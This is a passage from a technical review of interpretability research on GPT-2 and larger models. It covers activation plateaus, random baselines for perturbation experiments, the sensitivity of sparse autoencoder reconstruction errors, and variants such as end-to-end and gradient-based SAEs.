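| 2 | 95.3% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 50.0% | 0.65 |
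| 8 | 4.7% | 2.99 |

The KL stays almost zero until the lead has shrunk considerably, and then it climbs quickly. The curve therefore looks like a plateau with an edge, even though the logits change at a constant rate. A large lead does keep the KL low for a while, which counts against Heimersheim's reason for dismissing the large-lead explanation.

How much room the output step leaves depends on the prediction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, introduced a measure of it called the Token Constraint Bound. They perturb the final hidden state h, the vector that the output matrix multiplies to produce the logits, and estimate how far h can move before the vector of probabilities changes by more than a chosen tolerance τ:

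δ = τ / √( Σᵢ pᵢ² |wᵢ − μ|² )

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its row in the output matrix, and μ is the probability-weighted average of these rows. The formula uses only first derivatives, so it is a local estimate. If only two tokens have nonzero probability, h can move 25 times as far when their probabilities are 99% and 1% as when they are equal.

Across 360 prompts with confident predictions, the bound tended to be larger when the top token's logit was further above the runner-up's (correlation 0.62). Across 309 more varied prompts, it tended to be larger when the probability was spread over more tokens (correlation 0.95). The second result doesn't apply to KL, because Liu and colleagues measure the straight-line change in the probabilities, which is small whenever each probability is small, whereas KL depends on how much the logits of plausible tokens shift relative to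 one another.

This matters for the July experiment because real and random base activations may lead to predictions with different confidence. If the random ones lead to less confident predictions, KL could rise sooner when they are perturbed, even without error correction in the earlier layers. The Token Constraint Bound can't show whether such correction occurs, because Liu and colleagues perturb h after all the layers have run.

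For this reason, the L2 distance between late activations is the stricter test. It doesn't involve the softmax and, unlike KL, isn't inherently flat near zero. If an L2 curve starts shallow and then steepens, the layers between the perturbation and the measurement must have caused the bend.

The L2 curve begins with a gentle slope instead of a flat line, and the transformer's architecture helps explain why. In the networks that Hänni and colleagues analyze, each layer replaces the activation with a new one, so rounding can remove a small error completely. In GPT-2, each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a flat curve would require later layers to cancel the perturbation by adding its exact opposite. If the perturbation didn't change the later layers' outputs at all, the final activation would still differ from the original by the perturbation's full length, and the L2 curve would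 be a straight line with a slope of 1.

Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison of starting points using L2 distance, with 1,000 perturbations for each kind of base activation. They had to perturb real activations further than covariance-matched ones before the L2 distance after the last layer reached 20. The plateaus around real activations are therefore not just a product of the output step.

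They also measured where the curves bend on the path from a real activation toward a covariance-matched one. On average, the slope of the L2 curve stayed within 10% of its initial value for about 15 units. The L2 curve was steepest after about 26 units and the KL curve after about 29. Using KL makes the plateau look flatter than it is but doesn't move its edge very far.

An L2 distance of 20 might still be a smaller relative change after a random base than after a real one, if random bases lead to longer activations at the end of the model. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, and Heimersheim and Mendel reported that the plateaus around real activations also appear with that measure.

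## Autumn 2024: the random baseline is corrected

Besides the plateau experiment, which compared two kinds of starting point, Heimersheim and Mendel ran a second experiment in July 2024 that compared directions. They always started from a real activation and moved it either toward another real activation or toward a covariance-matched random one. GPT-2's output changed sooner on the way to the real activation, which they took as a sign that the model is more sensitive to directions made of features. In September, Heimersheim added a note to the report saying that he had become less confident in this result. By then he and Daniel Lee had found that the comparison was flawed because both kinds of move partly erase the starting activation.

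### Moving toward another real activation

Heimersheim wanted to test feature directions without relying on an SAE to find them. Heimersheim and Mendel instead used differences between pairs of real activations, which they called "poor man's feature directions". If each activation is a sum of a few features, so is the difference between two of them. Heimersheim expected each difference to contain a couple of hundred features, about half of them with a negative sign. A random vector should be spread over many more features, so an activation should have to move farther toward it before any of them crosses a threshold.

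Heimersheim used the same setup as for the plateaus and gave all directions the same length. In every case he looked at, the KL divergence jumped at a smaller distance or angle when the target was real. The angle at which KL passed 0.5 separated the two kinds of target reasonably well, although he thought the curves looked more distinct than the histograms of these angles.

He then tested whether a real target is a local maximum of sensitivity. He mixed three targets in varying proportions and measured the angle at which each mixed target raised KL to 0.5. With one real target and two random ones, the model appeared most sensitive at the pure real target. If single features were local maxima too, researchers might find them by searching for such maxima. But Heimersheim had tried only two random directions in a 768-dimensional space. He also expected that a direction made of many features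 would not be a maximum within the space those features span.

Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison of targets with 1,000 perturbations of each kind, using the L2 distance after the last layer. On average, the curve was steepest after 20.6 units on the way to a real activation and after 26.2 on the way to a covariance-matched one. The standard deviation was about 5 units in both groups, so the distributions overlapped considerably. The average distance to the target was about 40 for both.

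### How much of the base a difference direction removes

Heimersheim had explained the result by the features that the perturbation turns on. In a note to the report, he acknowledged that this explanation ignores the "slight dampening" of features already active in the base activation. The dampening isn't slight, however. Moving a fraction s of the way from the base x to a target t gives

x + s(t − x) = (1 − s)x + st

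Halfway to the target, every feature in x has lost half its strength.

One can also express this as an angle. Suppose x and t both have length r, and the cosine between them is c. Then t − x has length r√(2 − 2c), and its component along −x is r(1 − c). The cosine between the perturbation and −x is therefore

r(1 − c) / (r√(2 − 2c)) = √((1 − c)/2)

For c = 0, the perturbation's cosine with minus the base is 0.71, so half of its squared length goes into removing the base. Two real activations usually have a positive cosine, so less of the base is removed. Giglemiani and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.42 at layer 1, measuring activations from the SAE's fixed offset instead of from zero. This is reasonable here because the offset cancels in t − x. With c = 0.42, the cosine with minus the base is 0.54, and removing the base takes 29% of the squared length. An isotropic random direction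 typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the base, either positive or negative.

Removing part of the base would make a perturbation stronger because whatever the perturbation adds is then larger relative to the base. Gurnee's rescaling test suggests that shortening an activation somewhat has little effect on its own. A step at right angles to the base turns it by 14 degrees if the step is a quarter as long as the base, and by 45 degrees if it is equally long. At the same two lengths, a step toward a target with c = 0.42 turns the base by 14 and 61 degrees. By this measure, the two kinds of step are about equally disruptive at first, and the step toward the target becomes more disruptive than the other as the distance grows.

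### Five kinds of direction

Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of direction to separate the effect of removing the base activation from other effects. In the table, x is the base activation, y is a real activation from elsewhere in the data, and g is a covariance-matched random activation. They scaled every direction to length 1.

| Kind of direction | Definition | Contains −x |
|---|---|---|
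| Isotropic random | a random vector, all directions equally likely | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | g − x | yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | g₁ − g₂ | no |
| Real difference | y − x | yes |
| Real mixture | y₁ − y₂ | no |

Heimersheim and Mendel had already used the two difference directions, but the mixtures were new. A mixture removes none of the base on average, because swapping the two activations reverses the direction and both orders are equally likely. An individual mixture may still remove a little of the base or add to it.

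There is also a reason to subtract one activation from another instead of using a single one. By the linear representation hypothesis, each activation is a fixed offset plus a sum of features. Subtraction cancels the offset and leaves

y₁ − y₂ ≈ Σᵢ [fᵢ(y₁) − fᵢ(y₂)] dᵢ

which contains only features. Some of them have negative strengths, however, and Lee and Heimersheim doubted that a negative amount of a feature means much to the model.

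### Why isotropic noise is a weak comparison

Gurnee and Lindsey had both suspected that isotropic noise was too weak a baseline. The formula for small perturbations, KL ≈ ½α²dᵀGd, shows when this is the case. Let v be a random vector with mean zero and covariance matrix C, so that the average of vᵢvⱼ is Cᵢⱼ. The average of vᵀGv is then

Σᵢⱼ GᵢⱼCᵢⱼ = tr(GC)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average squared length of v is tr(C). If the length doesn't vary too much, the average response to a direction of length 1 is about

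tr(GC) / tr(C)

This is an average of the sensitivities in different directions, weighted by each direction's share of the noise variance. Isotropic noise weights all 768 dimensions equally, so the average is tr(G)/768.

Suppose ten perpendicular directions have a sensitivity of 100 and the other 758 have a sensitivity of 1. Isotropic noise then has an average response of (10 × 100 + 758 × 1)/768, or about 2.3. Noise with half its variance in the ten sensitive directions has an average response of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, so at the same small length it causes 22 times as much KL. Isotropic noise would have to be 4.7 times as long to match it. This difference arises even though neither kind of noise is based on particular features.

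Matching the covariance doesn't always increase the effect of noise, because real activations may vary little in the directions to which the model is sensitive. If they hardly varied in the ten sensitive directions in this example, matched noise would produce an average response of about 1, less than half the response to isotropic noise.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this from three models with seven to eight billion parameters. They studied steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior. Each vector was the average difference between activations for prompts with and without some behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. They also computed how sharply a loss curves as the vector changes. The main term of this curvature is essentially G averaged over prompts. The 15 directions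 of greatest curvature contained 1–5% of the steering vectors' squared length, compared with about 0.4% for an isotropic vector. The activation differences therefore had several times more of their squared length in sensitive directions than chance would predict, though most of it lay elsewhere. Steering vectors aren't random samples of activation differences, so this is only a rough indication for mixtures.

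### The results in GPT-2

Lee and Heimersheim ran the comparison mainly at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, on about two million tokens. They chose this layer because they also wanted to test SAEs that other researchers had trained there. Their longest perturbations exceeded the average distance between two activations, so at that length difference perturbations typically went past the target activation and gave the base activation's features a negative sign.

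Difference directions changed the output more than mixtures did, for both real and covariance-matched activations. Covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect as real mixtures and a stronger effect than isotropic noise. As in the July result, real differences had a stronger effect than covariance-matched differences. A rerun with 15 million tokens showed the same pattern.

Lee's (2024) longer post on these experiments includes a check at layer 2, where differences again caused more KL divergence than mixtures. The gap was minimal when he instead measured L2 distance after the last layer, so the size of the baseline problem depends on the metric.

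Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the negative base component had probably influenced the July result, since the advantage of real over matched activations nearly disappeared without it. But this component can't be the whole explanation, because real and covariance-matched differences both contain −x, and since their targets have the same mean and covariance, they remove about the same amount of the base on average. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw the advantage when they rotated the base, and rotation by a given angle reduces the component along the base by the same amount for every target.

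For small perturbations, the formula leaves little room for any average advantage of real targets. If μ is the mean activation, the average response to a difference direction is about

[tr(GC) + (x − μ)ᵀG(x − μ)] / [tr(C) + |x − μ|²]

This depends on the targets only through their mean and covariance, which are the same for both kinds. By the same reasoning, the two kinds of mixture should respond alike at small lengths, even if only one is made of a few features. Their similarity is therefore informative only at larger lengths, where the formula no longer holds. The advantage of real differences must also arise mostly there.

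A plausible reason is that a real difference leads to a point the model treats as a normal activation. Giglemiani and colleagues also divided the path to each target into 100 equal steps, so that step 50 was always halfway. The L2 curve was steepest at step 52 on average for real targets and at step 65 for covariance-matched ones. They suggest that the model treats the vector as a noisy version of the base until about 30% of the way, and as a noisy version of the target from about 70% on. This account fits a path between two real activations, but a covariance-matched target may not give the model anything comparable to switch to. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, later found that larger models process such vectors measurably differently from real activations.

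If this explanation is right, the July experiment measured sensitivity to a change from one real activation to another, including the removal of the base. That sensitivity would still be a real property of the model, but it wouldn't show that the individual features in a difference are sensitive directions. A mixture of two unrelated real activations is a better test of that, because it contains features without leading from the base to another real activation.

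The mixtures gave almost no sign of such sensitivity, but this isn't strong evidence against error correction, because a mixture of many features may be too diffuse to cross thresholds much earlier than noise. Suppose that a real activation contains about 30 features of equal strength, so that a mixture contains 60, half of them negative. A mixture of length 1 then raises 30 features by 0.13 each, while an isotropic perturbation of length 1 raises only about 4 of 24,600 randomly oriented features by at least that much, so the mixture has an advantage. With 200 features in the mixture, which is closer to what Heimersheim expected, it raises 100 features by 0.07, while the isotropic perturbation raises about 600 by at least that much, and the mixture no longer has an advantage. Only a perturbation along one or a few features could test the prediction properly.

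### SAE errors against the new baseline

The correction also affected Gurnee's puzzling finding that SAE reconstructions change GPT-2's predictions much more than isotropic noise of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim repeated his test with the same SAEs and confirmed the gap. They then replaced the isotropic noise with a covariance-matched or real mixture of the same length. With either mixture, the average KL was usually closer to that of the SAE reconstructions than it was with isotropic noise. At layer 6, covariance-matched mixtures gave nearly the same average KL as the reconstructions for SAEs with different values of L0.

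Outside layer 6, the relation between SAE errors and mixtures varied considerably from layer to layer. Lee listed the reason as an open question and thought it might lie in the baseline, the SAEs, or some peculiarity of certain layers. Lee and Heimersheim's conclusion that SAE errors are "no longer pathologically large" is therefore well supported for layer 6 but less well supported for the model as a whole.

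The formula suggests why the baseline could fit well at one layer and poorly at another. A mixture takes its covariance from whole activations, whereas an SAE error contains only what the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the SAE reproduces the directions of greatest variance well, its errors have relatively more of their length in other directions than a mixture does. They cause more KL than mixtures if the model is especially sensitive to those other directions, and less if it isn't. Both the SAE's errors and the model's sensitivity can change with the layer. A closer baseline would be random noise with the covariance of the SAE errors.

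SAE errors can also remove part of the base. When an SAE misses or underestimates a feature of x, the error contains that feature with a negative sign, much as in Lindsey's ablations. Gurnee had ruled out the overall length of the reconstruction as the cause, but his test couldn't rule out that removing particular features does more damage. Mixtures don't systematically remove features of x, so this removal could partly explain the difference at any layer where SAE errors do more harm than mixtures.

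### What each baseline can establish

If a direction has a stronger effect than isotropic noise, its effect isn't due to the length of the perturbation alone. But the direction may still be no more special than any other direction in which activations vary. To show that it is more special, it must also have a stronger effect than a covariance-matched mixture of the same length. A real mixture also controls for structure that the covariance doesn't capture, such as clustering. For this reason, Lee and Heimersheim didn't consider covariance-matched vectors ideal, but the two mixtures had nearly the same effect in their averages.

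Difference directions are suitable for studying what happens as one activation is moved toward another, provided they are compared only with other differences. Comparing a difference with an SAE latent would be unfair, because adding the latent doesn't remove the base activation, as adding a difference does.

An SAE error that has the same effect as a mixture isn't necessarily harmless. A mixture replaces some of the information in the activation with features from unrelated texts, which makes it a lenient standard for an error, even though it is a demanding one for a feature direction. SAE errors that do as much damage as random activation differences of the same length still change the prediction more than isotropic noise would, but with the new baseline that damage no longer needs a special explanation.

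All of these comparisons use averages. Lee and Heimersheim justified this by assuming that functionally more important directions change the output more on average. In individual curves, both kinds of mixture still generally had more effect than isotropic noise, but the pattern was less clear.

Averages are an especially limited test of SAE errors, because Gurnee had found that many reconstructions were no worse than random noise while many others were much worse. Suppose that an SAE causes a KL of 0.1 at nine tokens out of ten and 2.1 at the tenth, and that a mixture causes 0.3 at every token. Both average 0.3, but the SAE fails badly at one token in ten. Finding such failures would require comparing each reconstruction with many mixtures of the same length at the same token, as Gurnee did with isotropic noise.

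### Later controls in larger models

Researchers working with larger models have since used controls that keep some of the structure of real activations. For example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made control directions for their 2026 experiments by averaging differences between randomly paired activations. These directions inherit the covariance of real activations, but the researchers compared the shape of the plateau boundary after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, so their work doesn't repeat the comparison of average strength.

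Their work confirms that a single isotropic baseline is impractical. They initially tried to set one response threshold for all directions, based on isotropic noise, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it after a very small rotation. Measured by KL, sensitivity differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions.

The problem also comes up when researchers test whether a steering vector works because of its specific direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares steering vectors with three kinds of random direction. One is isotropic and preserves only the length. Another lies within the eight directions in which activations vary most. The third takes the activation differences from which the steering vector was built, gives each a random sign, and averages them:

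v = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢδᵢ, with εᵢ = +1 or −1 at random

Here δᵢ is the activation difference for the i-th pair of prompts. The random signs are meant to remove the contrast the pairs share while keeping the rest of the procedure. The resulting vector can still point partly along the original steering vector by chance, so it isn't a perfectly neutral control.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reverses the approach of Lee and Heimersheim, who kept the length fixed and compared the resulting KL. It adjusts random directions until they disturb the predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, then compares the effect on the intended behavior. The steering vectors scored 0.124 on average on a scale of how far the behavior moved in the intended direction, while the random directions stayed near zero. The steering vectors therefore did more than disrupt the model. But each comparison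 used only 20 random directions, which is too few for a reliable significance test.

These experiments support the idea that the choice of random direction can change the outcome, but they don't measure the average KL of differences and mixtures. The evidence for the ordering that Lee and Heimersheim found, including the near equality of real and covariance-matched mixtures, still comes from GPT-2 small.

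## Autumn 2024: which reconstruction errors change the output

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the errors of ordinary SAEs do about as much damage as random activation differences of the same length. An SAE might do less damage if its unavoidable errors were ones that barely change the model's output. In 2024, two groups tried to achieve this by including the model's output in SAE training. A third group tested whether combining an ordinary SAE's latents can produce new activations that the model processes like real ones.

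### Errors of equal length and unequal cost

Ordinary SAE training minimizes the squared length εᵀε of the reconstruction error ε = SAE(x) − x. But a small error changes the prediction by about ½εᵀGε, which depends on the error's direction as well as its length.

Suppose that dᵀGd is 0.1 along one direction and 0.001 along another. An error of length 2 worsens the prediction by 0.2 nats along the first and 0.002 along the second, but adds 4 to the training loss in both cases. Suppose also that the SAE can use one more latent to shorten either the first error to 1.2 or the second to 1. Training favors shortening the second, because this reduces the squared length by 3 instead of 2.56. That improves the prediction by only 0.0015 nats, whereas shortening the first error would have improved it by 0.128.

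In GPT-2 small, the differences between directions are much larger than this, and the participation ratios of G suggest that at most a few dozen directions account for most of the sensitivity. Wang and colleagues prove that an error with no component along the k most sensitive directions changes the output by at most half the next eigenvalue times the error's squared length. An SAE could therefore make large errors with little effect on the output if those errors avoided the few dozen most sensitive directions. However, these directions change with the context, so the SAE can't just avoid a fixed set.

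Two reconstructions of the same data can have the same squared error and sparsity but affect later layers differently. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example. Both reconstructions use one latent per activation and have the same squared error, but each gets a different coordinate wrong. A later layer that reads only the first coordinate is affected only by the reconstruction that gets that coordinate wrong.

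Even weighting by G can mislead when errors are large. Suppose errors along some direction barely change the prediction up to a length of 20, then change it abruptly. One SAE makes an error of length 10 in this direction at each of ten tokens. Another reconstructs nine tokens perfectly and makes an error of length 31.6 in the same direction at the tenth. Both have a total squared error of 1,000, and if G is the same at every token, they also have the same total ½εᵀGε. But the first SAE barely changes any of the ten predictions, while the second changes one of them substantially.

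In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added isotropic noise of various lengths to activations in GPT-2 and found that the length of the noise correlated only weakly with the change in loss. The effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. Multiplying the perturbation by the gradient of the loss generally predicted the change better than length did, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

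### Training an SAE on the model's output

The most direct remedy is to train the SAE on the quantity one cares about. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the activation with SAE(x), ran the rest of the model, and minimized

KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Here y is the original prediction, ŷ the prediction with the SAE in place, zᵢ the value of latent i, and φ the weight of the sparsity penalty. The model's own parameters stay fixed. Braun and colleagues call an SAE trained this way "end-to-end" and an ordinary SAE "local".

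This loss contains no term for the length of the error. For small errors, the KL term is approximately ½εᵀGε, and swapping its two arguments makes no difference to second order, so end-to-end training already weights errors by G. For larger errors, the loss still uses the exact KL, which includes the effect of crossing a plateau's edge. Because the SAE replaces activations at every position, the loss also includes effects on later tokens.

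Braun and colleagues compared the methods mainly at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with up to 46,080 latents per SAE. At the same L0, end-to-end SAEs increased the model's loss by less than 45% as much as local ones. For a closer comparison, they chose three SAEs that increased the loss by similar amounts:

| SAE | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
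| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Purely end-to-end SAEs lead to predictions similar to the original model's, but they change the activations in later layers much more than local SAEs do. The model may then be reaching its prediction by a different computation. These larger changes are expected if most directions have almost no effect on the prediction, because KL then does little to keep the reconstruction accurate in them. To reduce the changes, the third SAE, the downstream variant, adds the squared error at all later layers to the loss. Its errors in the late layers are about as small as those of a local SAE, and it keeps most of the end-to-end SAE's gain in sparsity.

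Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error directions of all three types of SAE, going well beyond the length of the actual error. For local SAEs, the average KL stayed low at first, then rose roughly linearly. This curve stayed close to the one for covariance-matched mixtures. At a given length, the errors of SAEs with a lower L0 had a stronger effect. Training on the squared length of the error therefore seems to leave errors in directions about as sensitive as those in which activations already vary.

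For the errors of both end-to-end types, by contrast, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Lee and Heimersheim expected the low part, since these SAEs combine long errors with a low KL. One likely reason for the steep rise is that training evaluates the output only at the reconstruction itself, so nothing keeps KL low further out on the same line. If so, the rise isn't a flaw in the reconstructions, because the SAE never produces those more distant points.

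End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training in Braun and colleagues' experiments. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final phase achieves most of the benefit. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then switched to

½ (|x − SAE(x)|² + α KL)

for the last 25 million tokens. He reset α for every batch so that both terms contributed equally. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the model with the SAE and the original model. It usually matched or beat end-to-end training on the same amount of data, except in a very sparse SAE with 20 active latents.

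Karvonen also tried making small corrections to the SAE's output and, following *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), adjusting the model to fit the SAE. Each method helped on its own, but combining them added little. Even a rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weight matrices achieved more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concluded that SAEs trained on squared error share an "easily correctable" source of error. A rank-2 adjustment is too restricted to adapt to the sensitive directions of every context, so much of the avoidable damage probably comes from something the errors have in common across contexts.

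A lower KL didn't always make the latents more useful. In SAEs with ReLU activations, Karvonen's final phase made it easier to identify a concept from a single latent, but made the latents less suitable for removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

In principle, one could also train an SAE to minimize εᵀGε itself. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that standard SAEs do not account for the distances defined by this kind of matrix, and leaves an objective based on them to future work. The practical advantage over KL may be small. Computing εᵀGε requires passing the error through a linear approximation of the later layers, which takes at least about as much compute as running those layers on the reconstruction. Running them gives the actual KL, which remains correct for large errors.

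G is more useful for choosing a perturbation in advance. For steering, Wang and colleagues look for the smallest disturbance of the prediction that still changes a concept's score by a given amount ρ. If q is the gradient of that score, the best small step is

δ = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, a substitute for the inverse when some eigenvalues are zero. In GPT-2 small, they recomputed G after every step, up to 30 times, because it is accurate only locally. They tested the method on changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". Steering along q itself caused a median of 1.3 times as much unwanted KL in GPT-2 small. In the early and middle layers of two models with eight billion parameters, the median was 1.8 and 2.5 times as much, though the advantage disappeared in the deepest layers they tested. So weighting by sensitivity can help at practical step sizes if one keeps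 updating the weights.

### Do end-to-end latents have a stronger effect?

If end-to-end SAEs represent what matters for the output, their latents might be especially sensitive directions. Lee and Heimersheim tested this by picking random latents that were active elsewhere in the data but not in the given text, and moving the activation along each latent's direction.

The latents of every SAE had a stronger effect than isotropic noise. Whether they also had a stronger effect than covariance-matched mixtures depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Within each type, latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had a stronger effect. A possible reason is that each latent has to cover more of the variation in the activations when fewer are active, which would push the latents toward high-variance directions. Lee and Heimersheim didn't test this.

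Lee and Heimersheim then compared one SAE of each type, each with an L0 of about 30. The purely end-to-end latents had the weakest effect. Local latents had a stronger effect than those of the downstream variant at short lengths, though the gap narrowed at longer ones. This surprised them. They suggested that end-to-end latents are spread more evenly over all directions, including many that hardly affect the model's output.

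For small perturbations, the formula for the average response to noise also gives the latents' average sensitivity, tr(GD), where D is the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ over all latent directions dᵢ. This equals the average sensitivity to isotropic noise if the latents are spread perfectly evenly.

The evidence that Lee and Heimersheim cite doesn't measure D. Braun and colleagues calculated the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbor in the same SAE, which was on average 0.166 lower for end-to-end latents than for local ones. But latents can be far from their neighbors and still be concentrated in sensitive directions. For example, a hundred latents that point along the hundred most sensitive eigenvectors of G are all perpendicular to one another. For the downstream variant, the cosine was only 0.04 lower than for local latents, and Lee and Heimersheim were unsure whether their explanation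 applies to that variant.

A measurement by Olmo and colleagues only partly supports the explanation. They took samples of 30 latents with low, medium and high similarity to their nearest neighbor and calculated the average absolute derivative of the loss along each latent. In an end-to-end SAE at layer 7, the average rose with similarity from 2.2 to 2.5 to 3.4 (in units of 10⁻⁵), so the more isolated latents had less influence, as the explanation would predict. But in an ordinary SAE the values were 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, so the end-to-end latents were at least as influential in every group. The samples are small and a derivative describes only very small perturbations, but these values are hard to reconcile with the idea that end-to-end latents are generally weak.

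The weak effect might also come from the design of the test. End-to-end training rewards a latent for its contribution in texts where it is active, at the strength it has there. Lee and Heimersheim instead added latents to texts where they were inactive, and gave each the same length. Since G depends on the context, a latent could have a large effect on the output in texts where it is active but very little in others.

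Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance at that L0. A local SAE needs a much higher L0 to preserve as much, and latents from SAEs with a higher L0 had a weaker effect. A comparison at equal performance would therefore be more favorable to end-to-end latents. The finding is best taken as a reason not to judge an SAE by how strongly its latents affect the output in arbitrary texts.

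### Choosing latents by their gradient

Olmo and colleagues wanted latents with a strong effect on the model's output. They kept the usual training loss but changed which latents the SAE may use, based on the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation.

This gradient is closely related to G. Let g_y be the gradient of −ln p_y, the loss if the next token is y. Then

dᵀGd = Σ_y p_y (g_y · d)²

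The sensitivity of a direction is thus the squared derivative of the loss along it, averaged over next tokens drawn from the model's own prediction. Olmo and colleagues use the loss for the text's actual continuation, which gives only one sample of this average. Unlike the KL, this loss usually has a nonzero slope at the unchanged activation.

They first compared the absolute derivative along differences between real activations with the absolute derivative along random directions. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, it was significantly larger along the real differences than along either isotropic or covariance-matched random directions. They took this as a sign that the output is especially sensitive to small changes along features.

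We would expect the advantage over isotropic directions if activations vary more in sensitive directions. The advantage over covariance-matched directions is harder to interpret. Two kinds of direction with mean zero and the same covariance C, chosen independently of the gradient g, have the same average squared derivative, gᵀCg. Their average absolute derivatives can differ, but the average for differences between real activations can be at most about 25% larger than for normally distributed vectors. Scaling every direction to length 1 could widen the gap, because a few very long activations could dominate the covariance, and therefore the random directions, without affecting most real differences. So the measurement doesn't establish that the features themselves cause the higher derivatives.

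The method builds on the TopK SAE, which keeps the k latents with the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Olmo and colleagues instead keep the k latents with the highest score

zᵢ (1 + β |dᵢ · g|)

where zᵢ is the value of latent i before the selection, dᵢ its direction, and g the gradient of the loss. The product zᵢ|dᵢ · g| estimates how much the loss would change if one removed the latent. The selected latents keep their ordinary values, and training still minimizes the squared error. But since only selected latents receive updates, the SAE learns to reconstruct activations from directions with a strong effect.

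They used β = 100,000. With a derivative of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is typical of their latents, the score is 3.5 times the latent's value. At this β, a latent with a value of 4 and a derivative of 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ scores 6, while one with a value of 2 and a derivative of 5 × 10⁻⁵ scores 12, so the second is selected first despite its smaller value. Setting β too high worsened both the reconstruction and the model's loss.

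At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, these gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and increased the model's loss slightly less. They also increased the loss less than TopK SAEs did in GPT-2 medium, large and XL. In GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 32, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, meaning that they no longer activated, compared with 43% for the TopK SAE. Olmo and colleagues suggest that the fluctuating gradients occasionally select unused latents, which lets them learn. In an end-to-end SAE, 29% of latents were dead.

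The gradient depends on the text's actual continuation, so a gradient SAE selects its latents using information that a TopK SAE doesn't use. Part of its advantage in loss may come from this information rather than from better latents. Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass through the model each time the SAE is used on new text.

The steering experiments avoid this problem because they use only the latents' directions. Olmo and colleagues applied the output matrix directly to each direction to find the tokens whose logits it raises most. They then added the direction to activations in arbitrary texts. On average, gradient latents raised the probability of their associated tokens more than five times as much as TopK latents did, and they raised the probability of other tokens less. The strongest latents were about equally strong in both SAEs. The averages differed because fewer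 gradient latents failed to affect their tokens.

The effects weren't very precise, however. In an example with a latent for artificial intelligence, Olmo and colleagues added a vector of length 100 at layer 5. Tokens not on the latent's list gained a total probability of 0.73 with the gradient SAE and 0.90 with the TopK SAE, so most of the prediction moved to them. The gradient SAE's better steering didn't seem to make its latents harder to understand. Three raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from judged gradient and TopK latents to be similarly interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

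Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that activation plateaus limit the method. If the model's response is nearly flat around an activation, the gradient there may give little information about which larger perturbations would leave the plateau. They considered favoring directions with large higher derivatives but didn't know how to do so efficiently. End-to-end training doesn't have this limitation, because it measures the output at the actual reconstruction.

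### Building activations from latents

Even if each latent is a direction the model uses, a real activation may be more than an arbitrary sum of a few latents. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this "bag of SAE latents" idea by building synthetic activations at layer 1 of GPT-2 small. To make each one, they took the latents active in a real activation and replaced them with others, keeping the original values.

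The simplest version chooses the replacements at random. The second replaces each latent with one of the ten that are active about equally often. The third, called structured, also reproduces some of the angles between latents. It first replaces the strongest latent with one that is active about equally often and has a cosine with the original close to 0.42, the average cosine between two real activations. It then replaces every other latent with one that has the same cosine with the new strongest latent as the original had with the old one. This version is built around the strongest latent because that latent accounts for about 49% of the total latent strength on average, compared with about 10% for the second strongest.

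Giglemiani and colleagues then moved real activations toward these synthetic targets, as they had with real and covariance-matched targets. The table gives the average step at which the L2 curve was steepest, for fixed steps of 0.5 units and for relative steps of 1% of the distance to the target.

| Target | Steepest change, fixed steps | Steepest change, relative steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 51.7 |
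| Structured synthetic | 43.5 | 55.7 |
| Frequency-matched synthetic | 49.6 | 57.1 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Covariance-matched | 52.5 | 64.9 |

With fixed steps, the structured targets behave almost like real ones, while random latents do little better than covariance-matched vectors. Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that real activations are more than collections of latents, because the relationships between the latents also matter.

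With relative steps, this ranking of the synthetic targets largely disappears. For all three, the steepest change comes 55–57% of the way to the target. Random latents match the distribution for real targets slightly better than the other two, although Giglemiani and colleagues write that they do worse. The rankings differ mainly because the targets are at different distances. Dividing the average length at the steepest change by the average fraction of the path gives a distance of roughly 39 units for structured targets, 43 for frequency-matched ones and 46 for random latents. The structured targets are closer because the method chooses their strongest latent to resemble that of the base activation, so much of their apparent advantage comes from a shorter path.

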